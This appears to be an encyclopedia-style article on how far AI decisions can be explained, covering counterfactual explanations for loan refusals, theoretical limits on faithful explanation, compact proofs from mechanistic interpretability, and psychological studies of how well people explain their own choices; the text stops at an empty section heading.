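# Degrees of explainability: how far an AI system's decisions and learning can be explained

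## What it means to explain a system's behaviour

In artificial intelligence (AI), explainability is the degree to which people can say what a system's behaviour depended on. Programs now help to decide who gets credit or medical treatment, and the people affected want to know why. The field is called explainable AI, or XAI. The name is recent, but Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, trace the work back to the mid-1970s, when researchers studied how to explain the output of decision-support programs.

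A person had written the rules of some early programs, so the rule behind a decision could serve as its explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) repeats an example from the literature on these programs. A user asks why a tax cut is appropriate, and the answer is that the preconditions for a tax cut are high inflation and trade deficits, and that current conditions include both. Most modern systems don't contain rules like this that could be quoted as an explanation.

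### Trained models

A model is a program that turns an input into an output, such as a loan application into a yes or a no, or a question into a paragraph. Developers build modern models as networks of simple processing units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. An algorithm, rather than the developer, sets the strength of each connection between neurons, which is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the model processes examples, and when it makes mistakes the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The result is a very long list of numbers that contains no written rule such as "refuse anyone who earns less than this".

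Developers train large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, in stages. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Fine-tuning continues the training on more specific data, to suit the model to a task or change its behaviour. For example, a developer might train a general model further on radiological images. Like pre-training, fine-tuning changes the model's weights without adding written rules.

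Nobody can read the reasons for a decision from a large model's weights, not even its developer, who can see every one of them. The model has billions or trillions of weights and spreads what it has learned over many neurons at once, so people struggle to identify the part responsible for a given behaviour. Bengio and colleagues conclude that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to the output it produced. Large models are commonly called "black boxes" for this reason. Interpretability techniques can look inside a model, but they need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them badly.

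### A refused loan

Wachter and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000. The applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Someone who asks why the model refused the loan could be asking any of three things.

One is why the model made this decision. The sentence about £45,000 answers that with a counterfactual, a case that differs from the actual one in a stated way and is used to see whether the behaviour changes. In the general form that Wachter and colleagues give, a model returned the score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on; with the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on instead, and everything else the same, it would have returned *p*′. One can find such a case by changing the inputs and watching the output, without looking inside the model. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions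 With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) gives an example with two changes: an applicant with an income of $30,000 and a balance of $200 was refused, but would have been approved with $35,000 and $400. Usually, many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal. Wachter and colleagues consider the ideal one to be the one that changes as little as possible, but they add that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, since applicants can alter some facts about themselves and not others.

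The question may instead be why the system tends to decide this way. The £45,000 figure applies to one applicant, with that applicant's debts, job and address held fixed. Others might get the loan on £30,000 or be refused it on £60,000. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats income in general needs to know how income trades off against everything else, for all applicants. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), a checklist for describing explanation methods, treats this as a matter of scope: an explanation may cover a single prediction, a subgroup (such as the self-employed) or the whole model. Explaining the whole model is harder. Anyone who can explain all of a model's predictions can explain any one of them, as Merry and colleagues point out, but many methods that work for one prediction do not work for the whole model.

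Or the question may be why training produced that tendency. The developer may have trained the model on records of which past borrowers repaid, and few borrowers on low incomes did. Or the records may have held only the verdicts of the bank's own loan officers, who disliked lending to people on low incomes whether they repaid or not, and training rewarded the model for agreeing with them. Either history could produce much the same weights. The applicant would then get the same counterfactual and the auditor the same general account, and neither would learn whether the model had inherited the officers' prejudice. Any trained system can acquire tendencies its developers didn't intend, because the quantity that training optimises often matches only part of what they want. Here the bank wants sound lending, but training rewards agreement with its records. A lasting tendency that a system acquires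 through training is a learned behaviour, as opposed to a single decision.

### Explanation and justification

An explanation is an account of what a behaviour depended on, given to a particular audience for a particular purpose. A justification is a reason that would support the decision, whether or not it produced the decision. People easily confuse the two because the same words can serve as either. For example, a clerk might tell a refused loan applicant that £30,000 is too little to carry the repayments. That is a sound reason to refuse a loan, but if the model had reacted to the applicant's postcode and would have refused at any income, the clerk has justified the refusal without explaining it. Counterfactuals can reveal this by raising the income step by step, with the postcode unchanged, to check whether the decision ever changes.

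Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the behaviour. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces its audience, whether or not it is faithful. The clerk's remark is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who thinks a person more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. A model with birth dates in its training data might learn the same association, and the faithful explanation of its refusals would then sound absurd but still be right. Merry and colleagues stress that the explanation represents the model and the model represents the data, so an explanation can be accurate about an inaccurate model. Such an explanation may reveal the model's inaccuracy.

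The law sometimes explicitly requires explanations to be faithful. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Broniatowski, 2021, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*). But applicants can rarely rerun the model, so they must judge the description mostly by whether it sounds right. This is a poor guide, because stated reasons sometimes turn out not to be the causes of a decision. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a psychological study of how people rely on AI, cites evidence that explanations can raise users' confidence in an output without making their judgments more accurate.

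### For whom, and for what purpose

Faithfulness alone is not enough either, because the person receiving an explanation must be able to understand it. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In the dispute over what the firm had to tell the customer, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The algorithm would be a completely faithful explanation, but most customers could not use it. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

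Merry, Riddle and Warren objected in 2021 that earlier definitions required something "understandable" without specifying who had to understand it. Their 2025 paper, *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, defines an explanation of a model as a representation of it in some language, for some audience and for some purpose. A model is explainable if there is a representation that is accurate to the model, is in a language the audience can understand, and achieves the purpose. "Language" here includes charts and formulas.

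One example is the prediction of heart disease. For a reader with statistical training, an equation with its coefficients may be enough of an explanation. A patient who wants to know what to change in daily life gets little from it unless a doctor interprets it. A New Zealand handbook for primary care presents a model of this kind as coloured grids of risk bands, such as 2.5 to 5 per cent. The grids are less precise than the equation but accurate at the level of detail they show, and a doctor and patient can look at them together.

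Purpose matters as much as audience. Wachter and colleagues list three things an applicant may want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to find grounds to contest it, or to learn what to change in order to succeed next time. The £45,000 counterfactual serves the last of these well. An applicant who suspects discrimination gets much less from it, because a statement about income gives no hint of whether the address counted too. Broniatowski makes a similar point with a rejected rental application. The applicant can use the information that a missing rental history was the problem, while a developer who has to repair the model wants the coefficients and the decision threshold. (Broniatowski would call only the developer's version an explanation and the applicant's an interpretation, but concedes that computer scientists often use the two words interchangeably.)

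If every explanation is relative to an audience, there may be no common scale on which to compare models, as Merry and colleagues accepted in 2021. By contrast, Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, defined explanations mathematically without reference to an audience. They hoped that explanations would be understandable to humans but held that this could not be formalised. They define an explanation as the output of a function *g*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), where *x* is the input and *h*(*x*) is the model's decision. An explanation is valid if the decision can be recovered from it, up to a small error. It is complete if the information in the input that is independent of the explanation does not help predict the decision. They prove that, for binary decisions and under certain conditions, a valid explanation is also complete.

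No applicant would accept "refused" as an explanation, yet it passes both tests, because one can recover the decision from it perfectly and nothing independent of the decision helps to predict the decision. That seems a strong reason to keep the audience and the purpose in the definition, even though it means stating them each time.

Merry and colleagues also distinguish an explainable model, for which a good explanation exists, from an explained one, for which somebody has produced and verified that explanation. In their scheme, this means pairing each hypothesis about what a part of the model does with evidence that it does so. They did this for PREDICT, a heart-disease model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use, which has 12 predictor variables and 3 interaction terms. A vendor who advertises an explainable system may therefore have no explanation to offer. The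 vendor's claim is also hard to refute, because Merry and colleagues' test can show that a model is explainable, but failing it does not show that the model is not.

### Why a yes or a no is not enough

Researchers have often treated explainability as something that a type of model has or lacks. Regression formulas and decision trees have it, neural networks do not. Merry and colleagues put the habit under strain with the simplest formula in statistics:

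*y* = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β*ₙxₙ*

A linear regression multiplies each variable *x* by its own coefficient β and adds up the results. With five variables, a lender could tell the applicant what each one contributed to the score and that the score is their sum. With ten thousand variables, a computer could produce the same kind of statement just as easily, and it would be just as true, but Merry and colleagues call that version "explanatorily vacuous". Almost no one could understand from it why the model decides as it does. Yet both models are linear regressions, so a yes-or-no label based on model type puts them in the same class.

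The label "explainable" is more useful when it specifies an audience, so that the short formula is explainable to loan applicants and the long one is not. But specifying an audience doesn't determine where the line falls, because if variables are added to the five-variable formula one at a time, no single addition takes a reader from understanding it to not understanding it. The number of variables isn't enough to decide the question either. Ten thousand variables that fall into natural groups, such as medications or laboratory values, may allow a good explanation group by group, while ten thousand arbitrary ones would not.

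Some philosophers would deny that complexity makes a phenomenon less explainable. *What is Interpretability?* argues that it does not, on any of the four most discussed philosophical models of explanation. The argument has some merit. On one old view, to explain something is to derive it from general laws and particular facts, and the long formula does entail the refusal, given the applicant's data. But a neural network's weights also entail its output, given its input. If entailment is enough, every model is explainable and the word no longer distinguishes one model from another. If an explanation must leave nothing out, no large model is explainable, including those that researchers have learned a good deal about.

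Most of the explanations people have are partial. They are true, but they hold in only some of the relevant cases or cover only some of the causes. They can be graded in four ways. An explanation can identify more or fewer of the causes of a decision. It can cover a larger or smaller share of the mechanism, a measure Merry and colleagues suggest, though they warn that nobody knows beforehand which share matters most. It can let an observer predict more or fewer of the system's other decisions, such as what happens to the next applicant on £40,000. Finally, if a system can describe itself, its account of what it learned in training can be more or less accurate. An explanation can do well on one measure and poorly on others. For example, the £45,000 counterfactual identifies a real cause of one refusal, but it covers none of the mechanism and predicts little about anybody else's loan.

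## Why a complete explanation of every decision is not available

A complete explanation of a decision includes everything the decision depended on, at a stated level of detail. Such an explanation is easy to produce at the level of arithmetic. A computer can log every multiplication and addition between a loan application and its refusal, but few people who ask why the bank refused a loan want that log. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, call a mathematical account of the processing steps explainability in the strictest sense, but they note that people find such an account very difficult to interpret for networks with millions of parameters.

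There are three main arguments that we cannot completely explain every decision an AI system makes. They concern the causes that lie behind each cause, the length of an exact explanation, and outputs that change when someone rewords the input. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

### The regress of causes

The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. In his example, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car together caused a crash. Each of these had causes too, such as the upbringing that made the driver reckless. There were also intermediate causes, since the corner and the oncoming car caused a swerve, which helped cause a skid. The process was continuous, so an account can go back as far as anyone likes and still omit steps.

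Another philosopher, Peter Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, described what it would take to omit nothing. An "ideal explanatory text" for an event would contain every link in the causal network that led to it, the mechanisms at work, and derivations of all the laws involved, at every level of analysis. If time had no beginning, or is infinitely divisible, the text would be infinite. The regress argument then runs as follows:

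1. Every cause of a decision has causes of its own.
2. A complete explanation would include all of them.
3. Nobody can state them all.
4. So nobody can give a complete explanation of any decision.

The first premise may not always hold. Railton points out that every theory contains some brute facts and fundamental laws that it does not explain, and some events have no explanation within a given causal model. But this does little to make a complete explanation available, because an explanatory history that ends somewhere can still be far too large to write down.

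The second premise is much weaker because it requires a complete explanation without specifying where that explanation may begin. If the question is how the application and the weights led to the refusal, the causes form a finite list, and the log contains them. If the question is where the weights came from, the answer is in the training records and the training algorithm, and the explanation can be limited to those as well. The argument applies equally to a struck match, so it gives no reason to think AI systems are harder to explain than anything else.

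Neither philosopher thought the regress made explanation futile. Railton proposed a continuum that ranks statements by how much they reveal about the ideal text. "Because it was unstable" explains a little about why a particle decayed, and a physics textbook explains far more. In his view, scientists aim to be able to write any part of a text on request, rather than to write out the whole, and they share the work. A chemist may not care where the reagents came from, though that may be a cosmologist's main interest. Similarly, an engineer might trace a refusal through the network, while someone who knows the bank explains why its loan officers disliked lending to people on low incomes.

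Lewis compared a complete explanation to coins that a shipwreck has scattered over the sea floor. Nobody will find them all, but each coin is worth having and is a clue to where others may lie. He was replying to Carl Hempel, who held that a proper explanation derives an event from laws and particular facts, and who had compared an incomplete explanation to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere.

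### Accounts as long as the system

The length argument does distinguish between systems:

1. Some systems' behaviour depends on very many factors.
2. That behaviour has no description much shorter than the system itself.
3. So an exact account of it is about as long as the system.
4. No person can grasp an account that long.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes two claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Unexplainability means that, for certain decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand a 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. Yampolskiy imagines a lender whose network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred, with the network's weights, would be exact but useless,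 because it would amount to a copy of the model. An explanation that named only the top two would be readable but incomplete, because the other 98 also contributed, and a decision based on two facts alone might have gone the other way.

Beyond that example, Yampolskiy offers a proof based on data compression. There are 2*ᴺ* strings of *N* binary digits but only 2*ᴺ* − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. This correctly shows that some strings have no shorter description, but not that the decisions of any actual model are among them. A network trained on loan records or English text has learned from data full of regularities, so there is no reason to treat it like a string picked at random.

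Yampolskiy's other proof relies on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in a given formal system. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. This correspondence depends on treating a proof that the decision was correct as the ideal explanation. For example, showing that a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves justifies the move, but doesn't necessarily explain why a chess program chose it. By contrast, if a program produced a certain output, one can always prove that it did by running it again on the same input and writing down the steps.

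Yampolskiy's paper proves less than its title suggests. He grants that systems range from fully explainable, such as a program for noughts and crosses, to completely unexplainable. Yet he concludes that "a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable", which goes well beyond "certain decisions". But the statement that the applicant would have got the loan with £45,000 seems to be both accurate and understandable.

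Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, formalizes the length argument. Rao treats a model as a function *f* from inputs to outputs and an explanation as a simpler function *g* that approximates it. Simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Rao proves that if *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, then *g* differs from *f* on at least one input. If *g* agreed with *f* on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, which contradicts the assumption that *K*(*f*) is larger.

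The result is proven but limited, because the one input on which the explanation fails might describe an applicant who will never exist. *K* also depends on the function a network computes, not on the size of the file that stores it. If a network with a billion weights computed a simple rule, that rule would be a short and perfect explanation. Rao also proves that explaining a model only near particular inputs is on average no harder than explaining it everywhere.

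Might single outputs still be easy to explain exactly? Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that applies input by input. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute from it, as precisely as one likes, the probability of every output the model might give. For an input *x*, an output *y* and a completely faithful explanation *e* of the model's behaviour on *x*, they show that

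−log *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

Here *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives to *y*, |*e*| is the number of characters in the explanation, and *L* is the largest number of digits used for any one character in the computer's code. *C*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*, and *c* is a constant. Anyone who has the explanation can recompute the model's probabilities and use them to encode *y*, and the code is short when the model gives *y* a high probability. The explanation and the code together describe *y*, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest description of *y*.

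When the right answers are complex and the model predicts them well, a completely faithful explanation of the model has to be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. They would usually give up complete faithfulness and explain only the behaviour that matters for the application.

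The theorem constrains explanations of short outputs much less. A loan decision is a single yes or no, so *C*(*y*|*x*) is tiny and the inequality rules out almost nothing. The word "refused" would count as a completely faithful explanation of what a model with no randomness does with one application, just as it would pass under Wolf and colleagues' definition. The limit matters for a long chatbot answer, because a completely faithful explanation must contain enough to reconstruct whatever the model supplied that was not in the question.

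The second premise is that the model has no short description. Nobody can confirm this by measurement for the models people use, because no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description. Suzuki and Wang instead point out that programs could not generate text well until large language models arrived, which is good evidence, though not proof, that no short program can.

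### What a shorter account costs

The results on length give little information about how much accuracy an explanation loses when it is shortened. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this loss on very small models in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what algorithm it has learned. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers (the type of network behind chatbots) from different random starting points to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models succeeded 99.92% of the time.

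The researchers then worked out how the models do it. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. To test how much this explains, the researchers used it to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some figure. Each proof has to assume the worst possible behavior from any part of the model it leaves unexplained, so an explanation that omits something important gives a poor guarantee. They estimated the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out, rounded to a power of two.

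| How the proof works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Split the model into its three paths and check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the account of the mechanism to avoid that enumeration too | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention step more cheaply | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 28–32% |

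The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee changes. The proof in the first row treats the model as a black box, so its guarantee is exact but it explains nothing. The proof in the second row is about four million times shorter, and its guarantee is only slightly weaker, by less than five percentage points. But making the proof another sixteen times shorter lowers the guarantee by a further 25 points.

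The last two rows show that a proof's length alone doesn't determine how tight its guarantee is. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs that simplified the attention step in the same way, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models that the simplification fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) concludes more generally that good explanations yield proofs that are both tighter and more compact. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) gives an example from networks that learn operations such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. For one such network, a proof based on the paper's own explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while a proof based on a rival explanation guaranteed 0%.

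Some of the loss may be unavoidable. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a model separately, each error was small, but the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The errors mostly did not build up, and the researchers suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why they don't. If so, the second premise of the length argument holds in practice in those cases.

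Later work has not removed the difficulty. In the earlier studies, researchers had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate the proof from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity in many layers of a model with a single list of features. The guarantees are informative for some individual layers but not for whole models, and the method is not yet practical for large models.

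### Outputs that change with the wording

A model can change its output when somebody swaps one word for a synonym. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They replaced a single word in each sentence with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database, and GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word or word fragment in 21% of cases. One might argue from this as follows:

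1. Some outputs change under a rewording that keeps the meaning.
2. The factors people accept as reasons, such as an applicant's income, belong to the meaning and stay the same.
3. A factor that stays the same cannot account for a change.
4. So no factor that anyone could state accounts for these outputs.

The first premise is plausible, although 21% probably overestimates pure instability, because dictionary synonyms often can't replace each other in context. GPT-2 is also old and weak by current standards, and the figure may not apply to newer models. The third premise is sound.

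But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the wording is a factor that an explanation can state. "It gave this answer because the sentence contained 'purchase' and not 'buy'" is short and may be true. Like explaining a refusal by the applicant's star sign, it would be faithful but implausible. It also doesn't generalise, because knowing that "purchase" determined the answer for one sentence tells us very little about the next. Instability is therefore more of an obstacle to explaining why a system tends to behave as it does than to explaining why it gave a particular output.

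The tools for explaining models can also be unstable. Researchers often train a second network to stand in for part of a model and express its activity as a short list of features with readable labels. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording the input. With one such network for GPT-2, the average overlap was equivalent to about 11 of the 20 features after a single word changed, and about 5 after a full paraphrase. A different type of stand-in for the same model was much more stable, with overlaps of about 18 and 14. In their illustration, a safety auditor blocks a request after reading features about growing a pathogen, but lets it through when a small rewording produces features about workplace culture instead.

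Ladner and Althoff retrained one stand-in network to follow GPT-2 more closely, which cut the largest discrepancy they could not rule out by about 90%. Even so, they could only prove that two or three of the top 20 features would survive rewording. They attribute this largely to GPT-2 itself rather than to the stand-in, which seems reasonable given how often GPT-2's predictions flip.

Chatbots add another kind of instability, since they usually choose each word partly at random. Lewis and Railton agree that one can explain a chance event, but not why it occurred instead of another outcome. In Railton's example, a gardener sprays a weed with a herbicide that leaves it a 5% chance of surviving the day, and it survives. The explanation is that the weed had a 5% chance and was lucky, and there is nothing more to know. Computers differ slightly because, as Suzuki and Wang note, they use pseudo-random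 numbers generated by a fixed procedure. A developer who records those numbers can reproduce the output exactly, though few users would feel they understood it better if they were told the numbers.

### Smaller questions

People rarely ask for everything a decision depended on. They usually ask a contrastive question, about why one thing happened rather than another. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 and asks why he went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. The answer is that Monash University invited him. He also went because he likes good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains, but it would be wrong to mention this, because he would have found them in any of the other places too. The answer to a contrastive question need only include what differs between the actual history and the alternative.

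This answers much of Yampolskiy's example of the hundred facts. The £45,000 counterfactual can leave out the applicant's other 99 facts, because they are the same in both cases, and still be exactly true. But if someone asks why a chatbot wrote this essay rather than a different one, the histories behind the two essays may differ in thousands of ways, in which case contrasting them doesn't shorten the explanation.

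Some systems are also small enough to explain in full, but even then success can be claimed too early. Small networks that learn modular addition (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) are a classic test case, and in 2023 researchers described an algorithm for one in terms people could follow. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that their account never explained how one type of layer does its part. Researchers later described that layer's behaviour by running through every possible input. This gives a complete record of the behaviour but does not compress it, much like the log of the refused loan.

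The arguments about length and instability also concern only some decisions. Yampolskiy's definitions refer to "certain decisions", Rao's theorem guarantees a mismatch on one input, and GPT-2 kept its prediction under 79% of the single-word changes. Some decisions of a large model may therefore still have good explanations.

Nobody has to understand the whole explanation at once. Railton's division of labour lets different people check different parts, and machines can check parts that no person would read, as they did with the 140 trillion operations. Yampolskiy objects that passing the explanation to another AI changes nothing, because an exact explanation is still only a copy of the model. That does not matter for checking, but a person who accepts the machine's result learns that a claim about the model is true without learning why. The compounding errors in Gross and colleagues' proofs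 also show that correct accounts of the parts may not combine into a useful account of the whole.

The three arguments support a narrower claim than the one they were meant to establish. If a model's behaviour has no short description, as is likely for large language models, no explanation of it can be both exact for every input and short enough to understand. A regulator who demands such an explanation from a developer is probably asking for something that doesn't exist. But none of the arguments rules out a short, true answer to a loan applicant who asks why a bank's model refused the loan instead of granting it.

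## How well people explain their own decisions

A loan officer who refuses an application can usually give a reason at once, in words the applicant understands. This is a self-explanation, an account that a person or a system gives of its own behaviour. It may not be faithful, even though nobody is closer to the decision than the officer. Psychologists have tested such accounts by changing something that affects people's choices and then asking them what affected their choices. Their answers were very inaccurate in some experiments and surprisingly accurate in others.

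### Stockings and nightgowns

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe two studies they ran in shops under the guise of consumer surveys. In one, 378 passers-by judged which of four nightgowns was the best quality. In the other, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured the items furthest to the right, and chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

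The researchers found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They suspect that shoppers look along the row from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen most of it. Because the stockings were identical, a fine knit could be a reason to buy a pair but could not explain why a shopper preferred that pair to the others. The nightgowns did differ, so some of the reasons people gave for choosing them may have been partly true. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

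In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon". The researchers expected this pair to make students more likely to say "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

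People also reported influences that didn't exist. Students read an extract from a John Updike novel in which a baby drowns, and some read a version that left out the description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how strongly the extract affected them, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause a response like theirs, rather than recalling how they decided. They base this judgment on theories they share with the people around them. These theories are often right, so people's reports will often be right too, especially when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice. For example, someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting them can easily explain why.

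The studies give little idea of how often everyday explanations are wrong, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. They admit, though, that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Comparing people with outside observers

If people use shared theories to explain their decisions, an outsider with the same theories should be able to explain those decisions equally well. Nisbett and Wilson report a test of this in which women read a long file about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her.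 The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then reported how each factor had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, said how they would expect such factors to influence such ratings.

The readers' reports about their intelligence ratings were very accurate, with a correlation of 0.94 between reported and real effects (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), but the outsiders' correlation was 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Each correlation covers only five factors, so the exact figures mean little. The better evidence is how similar the two groups' answers were, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.99 between them.

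An observer control compares a person's explanation of their own decision with an outsider's explanation of it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that researchers should credit people with awareness of an influence only if their reports are more accurate than an observer's. Greater accuracy would suggest that people have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that someone observing their behaviour does not have. The clothing studies had no observer control, so they show that people were wrong but not whether a stranger would have done better.

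An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan may not care whether the loan officer has privileged access to their own reasoning. If the officer knows the bank's rules, followed them and recites them, the explanation is faithful even if a colleague could have given it. Nisbett and Wilson make a similar point about stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, who had been taught which factors to weigh and whose accounts of how they weighed them at least partly matched their actual judgments. But an officer who relies on the rules to explain decisions will be wrong when something else decided the case, such as a dislike of the applicant, and applicants have the most reason to question those refusals.

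### Defending a choice one never made

The clothing studies can't show that any particular shopper was mistaken, since some people would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, used a card trick to avoid this problem. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

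People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% even including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. In most of the other cases, people explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. One man said he liked earrings, which only the woman he had turned down was wearing. About 13% of the explanations for switched photographs mentioned something found only in the rejected face, while about 11% still described the original choice. For example, one person was shown a woman who looked solemn but praised her smile. Many of the other explanations could have applied to either face.

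Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Independent raters found explanations of switched choices as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones. A true account and an invented one can sound the same, so this finding doesn't establish that people also invent most of their ordinary explanations, a possibility the researchers raise. It does show why sounding right is a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful.

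Other experiments have found similar detection rates. When Johansson and colleagues tried the trick with jam and tea in a supermarket, people noticed about a third of the switches. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people detected 34% of switches between neutral faces and 18% of switches between sad faces.

However, people may notice a switch and say nothing. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents pointed out about 10% of switches at the time, but reported more than half when asked later. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) studied this gap in 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. Participants pointed out 56% of the switches at the time. After the researchers revealed the manipulation and asked which pairs had been switched, the total rose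 to 92%. On average, each participant wrongly named fewer than one unswitched pair, so they weren't just guessing. Their pupils also widened more after switches they didn't mention than after ordinary trials, which suggests surprise.

Ten people never objected to a switch during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures anyway.

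Switches were easier to spot here than in the original experiment because there was no sleight of hand, people looked at the switched picture for five seconds before they spoke, and each person saw eight switches. The 92% can't be applied to the participants in 2005, but it shows that failing to mention a switch is poor evidence of failing to notice it. This makes people's self-knowledge look better, but it doesn't make their explanations more faithful. If Grassi and colleagues are right, many people know what they chose and still give reasons for the opposite choice when the situation seems to call for it.

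### Knowing more than one can tell

Self-explanations can also leave out things a person does know. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", a line that Nisbett and Wilson quote. Skilled people can do things they cannot describe, and can tell things apart without being able to say how. An experienced loan officer might sense that something is wrong with an application but be unable to say what. "It didn't feel right" may then be a faithful explanation, though not a very informative one. Nisbett and Wilson's title reverses Polanyi's remark, because their participants described in detail causes that had not affected them.

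Even ordinary acts of memory are hard to explain. In an example Nisbett and Wilson borrow from the psychologist George Miller, people can instantly give their mother's maiden name, but when asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it came to them.

People also overestimate how much they could explain if they tried. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell after they tried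 to explain the mechanisms. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. The experiment concerns devices such as zips, so it doesn't directly measure how well people explain their own decisions. But it gives some reason to doubt that people can tell how good their explanations are before anyone asks for details.

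### Measuring the weights behind a choice

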